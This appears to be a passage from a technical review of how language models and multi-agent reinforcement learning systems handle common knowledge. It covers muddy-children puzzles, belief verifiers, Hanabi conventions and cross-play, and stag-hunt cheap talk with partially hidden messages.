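With full sight, the first four models applied the standard solution to new stories almost as well as to the original. Earlier research would suggest a larger drop, since it found that models did worse on arithmetic problems when the names and numbers changed. With partial sight, every model's score dropped sharply. Scores as low as 0.04 and 0.08 mean a model was hardly ever right, most likely because it kept answering "I don't know".

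Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly even with full sight, perhaps because of the format. The prompt required models to write their answer on the first line and explain it afterwards, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to answer without working through the puzzle first. The four models that did well with full sight all reason at length before they reply.

The full-sight puzzles are also easier than they look. If the model sees v muddy faces, the deciding round is v − q + 2, whether its own forehead is muddy or clean. If its forehead is clean, the muddy children said in the previous round that they knew, and if it is muddy, nobody has said so yet. The right answer in the deciding round is therefore "No" if anyone has already claimed to know and "Yes" otherwise. This check solves all 100 full-sight puzzles in every story.

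### Three children who each see one other

A small example shows why the usual solution fails when the children can't all see one another. Child A sees only B, B sees only C, and C sees only A. All three know who can see whom. A and C are muddy, and their father announces that at least two of the children are. Four worlds are compatible with his announcement.

| World (A, B, C) | Who would know in round 1 |
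|---|---|
| 110 | Only B, who would see that C is clean |
| 101 (the actual world) | Only A, who sees that B is clean |
| 011 | Only C, who would see that A is clean |
| 111 | Nobody |

By the usual rule, the muddy children know in round m − q + 1. Here m and q are both 2, so A and C should both know in round 1. But only A does:

1. A sees that B is clean. At least two children are muddy, so A and C must be.
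2. B sees that C is muddy. B could still be clean, as in 101, or muddy, as in 011 and 111.
3. C sees that A is muddy. C could still be clean, as in 110, or muddy, as in 101 and 111.

C learns the rest from A's answer. A sees only B, so A can know whether it is muddy only if B is clean, and then the two muddy children must be A and C. C therefore learns that it is muddy, even though A can't see C's forehead, and B learns that it is clean.

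A child who applied the standard solution could easily go wrong here. In the standard version with q = 2, a child who sees one muddy face answers yes in round 1. B sees one, so B would falsely claim to be muddy. If C instead used the check described above, C would hear A claim to know and wrongly conclude that C was clean. C also has to know whom A can see. If C thought that A could see both of the others, C could infer from A's answer only that exactly one of B and C was muddy.

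Gabay and colleagues' partial-sight puzzles require the same kind of reasoning with ten agents. At least eight agents are muddy, which leaves 56 possible worlds, and the deciding round is always the third. Their solver removes worlds after each round of answers, as in the standard puzzle. In one printed example, four agents can see their own foreheads and say in round 1 that they know. They would have known in any case, so their answers reveal nothing, and the solver removes worlds only because the other six don't know.

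### How much the low scores prove

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models solve standard puzzles by recognising a familiar structure and have only a limited ability to reason about knowledge. The evidence for pattern recognition is fairly good. The puzzles have the same logic in all seven stories, so a model that worked by ruling out possible worlds should do equally well on each. But with partial sight, GPT-5 scored 0.56 on the new stories and only 0.34 on the classic ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the familiar stories trigger misleading associations. GPT-5-nano did better on the classic stories, which suggests that it relied on recognising them.

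The evidence for a limited ability to reason about knowledge is weaker, because the partial-sight puzzles are harder in other ways too. A model has to read a table of 100 entries and keep track of up to 56 worlds through two rounds of answers, and one slip can make the answer wrong even if the model understands the method. A useful control would be a puzzle with as many steps that doesn't involve reasoning about knowledge. If models failed on that just as often, the problem would be long calculations in general. Presenting the full-sight puzzles with a table would also help, since the two kinds of puzzle currently differ in format as well as in logic.

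The models also had no tools. The core of Gabay and colleagues' solver is 24 lines of pseudocode, and a model that can write and run programs might solve every puzzle by writing a similar solver. Gabay and colleagues propose testing models that can keep track of the worlds in an external memory. All nine models are older than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what an up-to-date agent with a code interpreter could do.

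The scores are more informative about logical omniscience. The prompt always contains enough information to determine the answer, so in the external sense of knowledge all nine models knew the answer to all 1,400 puzzles, including those they got wrong. The scores measure how much of this implicit knowledge the models made explicit. A logically omniscient agent would also give the same answer to two versions of a puzzle that differ only in wording, but GPT-5 did not.

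One agent's failure can also mislead the rest of its team. In the example with three children, if A said that it didn't know, B would wrongly conclude that all three were muddy. The benchmark doesn't test for this, since all the other agents in its prompts reason perfectly. The experiments with live teams, described in the section on coding partners and group orders, are closer to this situation.

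### How many steps models reason about others

Economists measure a related ability with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the player closest to two thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so a rational player never guesses above 66.7. If everyone knows that everyone is rational, nobody guesses above 44.4, and each further level of mutual knowledge multiplies this limit by two thirds. If rationality is common knowledge, everyone guesses zero.

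People's first guesses are well above zero, and in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment they averaged 36.7. The usual explanation, level-k theory, is that players differ in how many steps they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and guesses 33.3, a level-2 player expects them to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and so on.

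Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses generally fell as the models got larger, which would mean that larger models reason more steps. There were two exceptions:

- The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 when Teo compressed its weights to four bits each, but 44.5 with eight bits and 39.2 with sixteen.
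- The 32-billion model guessed 44.4 nearly every time, whatever the temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's output varies).

These exceptions suggest that a guess is an unreliable measure of reasoning depth. The small model is unlikely to have reasoned through an almost endless number of steps when compressed to four bits and hardly any with eight. A guess of 44.4 is two steps from 100 but less than one step from 50, so the number of steps depends on where the model started, which we can't tell from the guess. A model could also have learned the equilibrium from a textbook and answered zero without reasoning about other players.

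More capable models guess lower. Teo cites a study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18. This is closer to the equilibrium, but if people average 36.7, the best guess against them is about 24.5, so a player who guesses 18 has reasoned too far.

Teo also had the models play a public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, a player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a contribution benefits the group but costs the player who makes it. People usually start by giving about half of their tokens and then give less as they see what others do. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

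The largest model did take account of other players when Teo told it what to expect from them. For each extra token the others gave on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on the temperature, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. But it didn't seem to revise its expectations from one round to the next, which muddy children need to do after each round of answers.

The models also failed to reason backwards from the end of the game. In the last round, a player can't gain anything by encouraging others to contribute later, so a selfish player should give nothing. If everyone expects this, the same argument applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when Teo told it that it was playing the last round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes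 that the models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with a type of game rather than calculating one from the situation.

Gabay and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for the standard puzzles. The explanation may not hold for stronger models. Teo notes that in Affonso's benchmark of 25 models and 38 games, capable models do stop cooperating in the last round. A single step of backward reasoning would produce this behavior, but so could a learned association with last rounds.

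### A verifier for nested beliefs

When a model can't reliably keep track of who knows what on its own, a separate component can help by checking the model's record. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, built such a component for small models that answer questions about nested beliefs. In one of their stories, John puts chocolate in a drawer while Mary watches. After he leaves the kitchen, she moves it to the table. The correct answer to "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?" is the drawer.

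The name refers to dynamic epistemic logic, which extends the method of removing worlds to events that only some agents witness. Each event replaces the current worlds with new ones, each of which pairs an old world with something that could have happened in it. An agent considers a new world possible if it considered both the old world and the event possible. When Mary moves the chocolate, the only event John considers possible is that nothing happened, so he still believes the chocolate is in the drawer.

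The verifier works as follows:

1. Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 stories. A program based on the logic computed the correct belief after each sentence.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its own step-by-step account of the beliefs in these stories. Some of its steps were right and some were wrong.
3. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the verifier, to tell the right steps from the wrong ones.
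4. When a small model has to answer a new question, it writes up to 1,024 accounts. The verifier scores the steps of each account, and the answer whose accounts have the highest total score wins.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the small models. Depth-0 questions are about where an object really is, depth-1 questions are about where someone thinks it is, and the story about Mary and John has depth 2.

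| Depth | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with verifier | Llama 3.2 3B alone | Llama 3.2 3B with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.2 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 90.0 | 43.2 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 82.5 | 37.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |

The small model could therefore often reach the correct answer, even though it usually gave a wrong one. Writing more accounts and taking the most common answer didn't help, so the improvement came from the verifier's judgement of the individual steps. In terms of logical omniscience, additional computation made some implicit knowledge explicit, but only when a verifier checked the steps.

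These gains probably somewhat overstate how much the verifier helps. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the step scores and report the best one, and the test stories came from the same generator as the training stories. On stories written by people, the verifier raised Qwen3-4B's score only from 84.4 to 89.4 per cent. In another experiment, the verifier chose among possible next steps while the model was still writing its account. This raised the average score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 60.4 to 87.0 per cent, but its score on the simplest questions, which asked where the object really was, fell from 96.5 to 80.0 per cent.

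The benchmark also has a rule that doesn't fit the theory of common knowledge. In a worked example in the instructions, Liam tells everyone in the room where some celery is. According to the example, this can change what Owen thinks Liam believes, but not what Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe believes. In logic, a public announcement would affect beliefs at every depth. Liam's listeners needn't believe him, since he may be lying, but that is no reason for the effect to stop at the second level. A model that applies the standard theory may therefore lose marks on questions about deeper levels of belief.

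### A record of what each claim rests on

In a long conversation, an agent can also err by relying on something the group has since abandoned. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which models performed 39 per cent worse on average when a task extended over several turns. The models often failed to correct an early mistake, even when later messages contradicted it.

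He and colleagues built a verifier that keeps a record outside the language model. A language model classifies each message as one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining it or revising it. An ordinary program then updates the record, which has four parts:

- a set of possible worlds, some more plausible than others;
- a list of claims, with their current status and the objections to them;
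- what each agent has publicly committed itself to;
- the earlier claims that each claim depends on.

He and colleagues calibrated the first part on the muddy-children puzzle. The record can also list which propositions each agent is aware of. Fagin and Halpern used a similar approach to separate explicit from implicit knowledge.

When an agent is about to make a claim, the program follows the links from that claim to everything it rests on, and accepts the claim only if all of its supports are still valid. It can also follow the links in the other direction to find what a withdrawn claim affects. In one of He and colleagues' scenarios, a team chooses software for editing documents together. Alice commits to one option based on three assumptions, including that the team won't need to handle long-running documents. Bob disagrees, and his dissent stays in the record. When the assumption about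 long-running documents later turns out to be false, the program should flag Alice's decision but leave alone a separate decision about who may access the documents.

He and colleagues tested the verifier on a benchmark that gives a long series of facts, later replaces 35 to 40 per cent of them, and asks for the current values. On questions that need only one fact, the verifier raised the accuracy of five models from 46–95 per cent to 94–98 per cent. In this test, it received the changes in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract every change from the raw text, the verifier still did better than a system that searches the text for relevant passages.

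The program's guarantees apply only to what is in the record. If the language model fails to detect that a message withdraws an earlier claim, the program will continue to accept conclusions based on that claim. The benchmark tests whether models keep up with changing facts and includes no questions about what one agent knows about another. The speed analysis of the program by He and colleagues assumes at most 12 agents and a list of worlds short enough to write out in full. That list grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 worlds.

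The program treats each recorded observation as a public announcement that everyone in the conversation has heard. This is reasonable for a single shared chat, but not for a team whose agents also send each other private messages. To track who knows what in such a team, the record would also have to include who received each message. The logic behind DEL-ToM does this for events that only some characters see.

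## StarCraft and Hanabi agents trained to use shared information

The language models in the last section had to work out what other players knew. A designer can spare agents much of this reasoning by building common knowledge into the algorithm that controls them. Researchers did this in 2018 with two systems, one for battles in the video game StarCraft II and one for the card game Hanabi. Both used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Simpler training methods now do at least as well in both games, but the two systems show what agents need to share to act as one team. Later work on Hanabi shows how badly agents can do without it.

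### Units that see each other

*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) treats each StarCraft unit as an agent that sees everything within a fixed distance and can't send messages. Suppose that in situation s, units A and B can see each other and both can see an enemy.

1. A sees B and the enemy, and knows how far B can see. A can therefore work out that B sees both A and the enemy, so A knows that s holds.
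2. B can make the same calculation, so B also knows that s holds.
3. Both units know s whenever it holds. By Halpern and Moses's induction rule, s is common knowledge, and so is the enemy's position.

A third unit, C, may have longer sight and see A, B and the enemy while too far away for A and B to see C. A and B don't know where C is or what it sees, so the three units have no common knowledge of the battlefield. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that in a group of any size, if all the members see one another, then whatever they all see is common knowledge. If even one member can't see another, nothing they see is common knowledge in the whole group, though it may be in a smaller one.

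Their method, MACKRL, lets units plan together using this common knowledge. Each unit has a copy of the same neural networks and goes through up to three steps:

1. A pair selector divides the units into pairs. Its only input is what is common knowledge among all of them, which may be nothing.
2. A pair controller receives what is common knowledge within the pair. It either chooses an action for both units, such as A attacking while B retreats, or leaves the choice to each unit.
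3. If the choice is left to the units, each picks its own action using everything it has seen.

A and B run the first two steps separately. Since they have the same networks and the same input, they arrive at the same plan, and each carries out its own half without exchanging messages. The third step is useful because a joint plan has to ignore anything that only one of them sees. If only A sees an enemy approaching, A may do better to react alone, even though B can't predict what A will do. The pair controller learns during training when following a joint plan is worth more than acting on private information.

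The method needs four things:

- The units' sight ranges are common knowledge.
- The units see without error. Otherwise B can't reconstruct exactly what A sees.
- All the units have the same networks.
- When the networks choose at random, as they do during training, the units use the same random numbers. After training, each network takes its most probable option, so the units no longer need these numbers.

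### StarCraft battles and faulty signals

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested MACKRL in three kinds of battle against an equal force controlled by the game. One had two long-range and three close-combat units on each side, and the other two had three and eight marines per side. MACKRL learned faster than three competing methods in all three battles, and its final win rate was about the same as QMIX's, then the leading method. It also won more often than Central-V, a method with the same settings but no joint plans. This suggests that common knowledge was responsible for the improvement, as does the behaviour of the pair controllers, which learned to choose joint plans mostly when the pair had several enemies in common view.

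The test with noise used a much simpler game. A coin toss selects one of two payoff tables, and two agents each choose an action. Sometimes both agents see which table is in use and receive a signal that this is common knowledge. At other times, each agent independently may or may not see the table. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then made the signal wrong at random for each agent, so that one might follow a joint plan while the other didn't. The agents' average reward fell gradually as these errors became more frequent.

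Shared random numbers help agents choose the same action when their probabilities differ slightly. Suppose A's network gives "attack" a probability of 0.60 and B's, because of noise, gives it 0.55. If each agent draws its own random number, they choose different actions 49 per cent of the time. If they both use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each attacks when that number is below its own probability, they differ only when the number falls between 0.55 and 0.60, which happens 5 per cent of the time.

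The StarCraft units had perfect sight, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues guarantee identical plans only under that condition. Robots with real cameras would have at best common p-belief about what they see.

Later results also weakened the case for common knowledge in these battles. The 2018 experiments left out independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of its surroundings, because it was known to do poorly. But in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that a newer form of independent learning matched or outperformed the leading joint methods on the same battles. Good play there evidently required less explicit coordination than researchers had thought.

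### Hanabi and the public belief

Hanabi depends more heavily on what players know about one another. Each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it plays correctly, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or number and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand, and everyone hears it. The team starts with eight hints, which it can regain by discarding, and the game ends after three wrong plays.

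Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-player system around a *public belief*. This is the probability of each possible combination of hands, given only the hints, plays and discards that both players have observed. Both players can calculate it and will get the same result.

A strategy based only on the public belief would ignore the partner's cards, which a player can see. The system therefore chooses an instruction that covers every hand the player might see. If it is Alice's turn and Bob is her partner, the instruction might be "If Bob's newest card is playable, hint red; otherwise discard your oldest card."

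1. Alice and Bob separately compute the same instruction from the public belief, using the same network and the same random numbers.
2. Alice looks at Bob's hand and does what the instruction says for that hand.
3. Bob sees her action. Both players rule out every hand for which the instruction would have led to a different action, and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

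This method rules out possible worlds, as in the muddy-children puzzle, but also assigns them probabilities. Alice's action works like a public announcement because the instruction she follows is common knowledge. Neither player has to reason separately about what Alice thinks Bob thinks.

Planning from common information comes from a 2013 control theory paper by Nayyar and colleagues. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates their theorem, a coordinator who sees only the common information and issues such instructions can in principle achieve the same expected reward as the best separate strategies. But two-player Hanabi starts with about 62 trillion possible pairs of hands, so Foerster and colleagues had to approximate the public belief by treating the cards as nearly independent and sampling possible hands.

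Their players averaged 24.17 points and had a perfect score in almost 60 per cent of games. Under the strict rules, which give a team zero if it makes three wrong plays, the average was 23.92. Independent learning later overtook this system too. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 24.53 under the strict rules for players trained independently, without an explicit public belief.

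### A hint that means more than it says

Foerster and colleagues' players developed a convention that a hint of "red" or "yellow" means "play your newest card". The partner played that card on its next move in over 80 per cent of cases.

Suppose the game has just begun, so only 1s are playable. Bob's oldest card is a red 4, his newest is a blue 1, and he has no other red cards. Alice hints "red", which points to the red 4.

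- Literally, the hint says that Bob's oldest card is red and the others aren't. Of the 40 cards that aren't red, 12 are 1s, so judging from public information alone, his newest card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable. The chance was also 30 per cent before the hint.
- Under the convention, Alice would not have hinted "red" if Bob's newest card were unplayable. This removes all the worlds in which it is, so Bob can safely play a card that the hint didn't even point to.

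All the strongest players Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours for this message. One likely reason is that a player can hint at a colour only if the partner holds a card of that colour. Nearly a third of opening hands contain no red card, but only about one in 15 contains neither red nor yellow. Conventions supplied roughly 40 per cent of the information the players had about their cards.

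### Partners trained separately

Such a convention is arbitrary. Another training run might settle on "blue" for the same message, or use "red" to mean "discard your oldest card". The agents' high scores come from *self-play*, in which they play with the partners they trained with. To test how agents do with unfamiliar partners, researchers use *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

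Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ran this test on 12 agents trained by the Simplified Action Decoder, a successor to Foerster and colleagues' method. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card". Both heard the same hint, so its literal content was common knowledge, but the strategy behind it wasn't. What an action reveals in such a case depends on what each agent knows of the other's strategy, as in Sierra Miranda and Studer's theorem.

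Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who do this match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever and always score 0.9.

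In Hanabi, the rules stay the same if the colours are swapped. Other-Play therefore shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. One player's red may be the other's green, so the agents can't learn that "red" has a special meaning. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised it to 22.07, while that task without the shuffling gave 17.65.

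Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with an Other-Play agent and a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Under the scoring used, players kept their points even after three wrong plays.

Shuffling colours doesn't prevent every private convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. The designer also has to know which labels are interchangeable.

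### Interpreting past moves literally

At the first level of *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. A random player might hint "green" whatever the rest of the hand contained, so the agent learns from the hint only which cards are green. But the agent still expects its partner to play sensibly from now on, so it is worth giving useful literal hints.

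A small game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point.

- Self-play agents invent a code with the light. In about half of cross-play games, the partner has learned the opposite code, and the pair loses 10 points.
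- Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random player might have turned it on for either animal. Alice removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 points with any partner trained this way.
- A level-1 player in the level-k theory expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point.

At the second level of Off-Belief Learning, agents interpret past moves as if a first-level player had made them. Each later level builds on the one before it. Conventions gradually return, but in principle each training run produces the same ones. The table gives average two-player scores from Hu and colleagues' tests. The last column gives scores for play with a bot trained to imitate people.

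| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents can thus score almost 21 points without any conventions, and conventions add about three more.

The designers in these tests still have to agree on a training method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* whether they must also agree on its details. They trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, in 22 versions that differed in details such as the type of neural network. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents scored poorly even in self-play and compared the other 11. Partners averaged 4.89 points when they came from the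 same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, so the details hardly mattered. The result covers only one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions.

### Language models at the card table

Researchers have also had general-purpose language models play Hanabi. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) concluded that the large models of that time were still far from solving the game on their own. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players. These scores count points from games in which the team lost all its lives.

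Part of the difficulty was keeping track of what each player knew. When the models had to keep their own notes instead of getting a list of possible cards from the game software, o3's average score fell by 1.2 points, and the average scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each fell by about 3.7.

Under the same conditions, however, scores didn't collapse when one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-mini agents. These mixed teams scored between the all-Grok 3 Mini teams, which averaged 14.9 points, and the all-o4-mini teams, which averaged 11.3. Ramesh and colleagues tried only this pair of models, so the evidence is preliminary.

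Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results by asking newer models to write a program that plays the game. Each model had two hours and was told its program would have to work with independently written partners, but it couldn't see the programs from other runs. It could test its program in self-play, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program with. The table compares Fable's programs with Off-Belief Learning, with a score of zero for any team that loses all its lives. The Will-Hanabi bot follows a published set of conventions that many people use.

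| Player | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's program, written with the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by that program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Fable's programs scored only about one point lower with unfamiliar partners. Off-Belief Learning did better in cross-play but failed with the Will-Hanabi bot, whose conventions it had no information about. With a written description of those conventions, Fable's program came close to the 21.05 points the bot scores with a copy of itself. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues combined both approaches by training a network through self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as the program.

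Programs written by different models also worked together in Yokai and in a cooking game, Overcooked V2. This is a rapid change. In an earlier 2026 study, Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by language models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated poorly even in simple tasks.

Shared training data may explain some of the success. All four models that Chirra and colleagues questioned could recall most of the Hanabi conventions, which may be why Fable's program did fairly well with the Will-Hanabi bot even without the description. Memory of the tests is unlikely to explain everything, though, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens in Overcooked V2, but its programs beat all the earlier methods in cross-play there.

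### One designer or several

A company that controls every agent in a team can build in common knowledge as the 2018 systems did, by giving all the agents the same strategy and the same view of a shared record. It then has to make sure their strategies continue to match. The agents whose scores fell from 23.97 points to 2.52 were all trained by the same method, so retraining one member of a team, even by the same method, can leave it coordinating poorly with the rest.

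Partners from different companies can't assume that they share conventions. A published convention can replace joint training, as the Will-Hanabi results show, but each side needs evidence that the other follows it. Paired with bots trained on human games, Fable's program scored about a point lower when it had been written with the conventions than without them. Chirra and colleagues caution that success in simulated games doesn't show that agents will coordinate safely with people in real settings.

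The shop's two agents can therefore use "amber" to mean "I will switch in one minute unless you object" if one operator has given both of them that rule. With an agent from another company, it is safer to write out the whole sentence.

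## A stag hunt in which agents see only some messages

Agents that share no conventions can still coordinate with one plain word if each expects the others to act on it. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested how well this works when agents don't hear everyone and when one of them lies. They used a stag hunt, a game in which the best outcome requires everyone to take a risk. Four agents each choose stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that chooses hare always gets 3 points, and one that chooses stag gets nothing if anyone else chooses hare. Before each choice, every agent broadcasts one word. This is called *cheap talk* because the word doesn't directly affect anyone's points or commit the sender to a choice.

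If q is the probability that all three others choose stag, choosing stag earns 10q on average and choosing hare earns 3, so stag is worthwhile if q is at least 0.3. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to choose stag, each must do so with a probability of about 0.67, because 0.67³ is about 0.3. If all three will do the same thing, a probability of 0.3 is enough. A broadcast that everyone hears can therefore help by making the others' choices more correlated, even if it adds little to an agent's confidence in any one of them. Common p-belief with p = 0.3 is enough for the whole group.

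### What one word adds

El Mir and colleagues built on an experiment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), in which four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played the game for three rounds. Without messages, their cooperation rate was zero. El Mir and colleagues give the rate with one-word messages as 96.7 per cent, but Madmoun and Lahlou give it as 48.3 per cent in both the 2025 paper and their 2026 abstract.

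The higher figure is probably correct. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups of two pairs of related models. These groups' cooperation rate with messages is 50 per cent in the table, yet the agents earned 30 points each over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone always chose stag. The table's rates for groups that could communicate therefore seem to be half what they should be, which would explain why 96.7 is almost exactly twice 48.3. The calculation may have counted messages as well as moves.

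The most successful word was "stag", which made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, probably because they don't name an action.

Groups don't always need the word to cooperate, since the pairs of related models did so 52 per cent of the time without it. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play a stag hunt that also required unanimity. The copies couldn't send messages, but they coordinated on stag almost regardless of how much they saw of one another's past moves. The zero result in the first experiment may therefore be typical only of groups that mix unrelated models.

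### Hidden words, with and without notice

El Mir and colleagues used the same four models and varied which words each agent could see. In a full broadcast, every agent saw every word. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words, so it missed those of one other agent. In a star, one agent, the hub, saw every word, and the others saw only the hub's.

In some trials El Mir and colleagues told the agents about these limits, and in others they hid the same words without saying so. Each combination had 20 trials of five rounds. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which all four agents chose stag, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first row comes from their ordinary version of the game.

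| Information in the prompt | Full broadcast | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: there are four players | 77 ± 13 | – | – |
| Disclosed: there are four players, and the agent sees only certain words | 70 ± 15 | 5 ± 5 | 0 ± 0 |
| Undisclosed: there is "a group of players" | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 13 |

An interval of ± 0 overstates the certainty, because even 20 perfect trials out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Each model also had the same position in every trial, and the temperature was zero, so the trials were closer to repeats of one game than to independent samples. But the result for the undisclosed ring also held in two other line-ups, where groups succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of rounds. Both line-ups included GPT-4o, and one included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

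The failure of the disclosed groups fits an older theory. Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* studies people who join in only if enough others do, and who learn of one another's willingness through a social network. It finds that cliques, groups in which everyone talks to everyone else, create the common knowledge these people need. In a ring of four, the largest clique is a pair. If all four agents say "stag", no agent knows that all four did, so that fact isn't even mutual knowledge.

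Choosing stag can still have the higher expected payoff. An agent that is 95 per cent sure each neighbour will choose stag needs to give the unseen player only a one-third chance of doing the same. In the disclosed ring, Llama chose stag 67 per cent of the time and Qwen 59 per cent, but DeepSeek chose it only 8 per cent of the time and Mixtral 7 per cent, which was enough to make nearly every round fail.

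People seem less easily discouraged than El Mir and colleagues' agents. In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (2018), Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues placed each of 165 people in a network with four programs. Participants joined a risky group project more often than Chwe's theory predicts, mostly when they knew more about the network. But those who saw the whole network also saw how many partners each player needed, so they had more information than the agents.

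In large networks, even perfect reasoners can sometimes coordinate when each sees only part of the information. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies infinite networks in which agents need to coordinate only with their neighbours and see every private signal within a certain distance. On a line, each neighbour sees one signal that the agent doesn't. If the risky action requires enough confidence, doubt about that signal spreads along the line until only the safe action remains, much as in the electronic mail game. On a two-dimensional grid, a neighbour sees many signals that the agent doesn't, but their average is predictable, so the agents can take the risk together. A ring of four agents is too small for this to help.

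### Coordinating on a false belief

Agents in the undisclosed ring saw as few words as agents in the disclosed ring but always chose stag. Perhaps each assumed that it had seen all the words and that everyone else had too. They would then have had a false common belief that everyone had seen the same words.

Suppose that A, B, C and D sit round the ring in that order and all say "stag". A doesn't hear C, but still believes that everyone said "stag", that everyone else believes this, and so on. All these beliefs are true, since the other three have made the same assumption. But A doesn't *know* that everyone said "stag", because its evidence doesn't rule out that C said "hare".

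Halpern and Moses call it *internal knowledge consistency* when agents act as if they had common knowledge and never receive information that contradicts this. El Mir and colleagues came close to guaranteeing it in the undisclosed ring, because they also hid the past moves of unseen players.

Such a belief is useful only if the hidden messages agree with the visible ones. If C said "hare" and meant it, B and D would see this and choose hare too. A would see only "stag" from B and D, hunt the stag alone and get nothing. The main experiment did not test this in the undisclosed ring, because no agent there chose hare.

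### Other differences between the prompts

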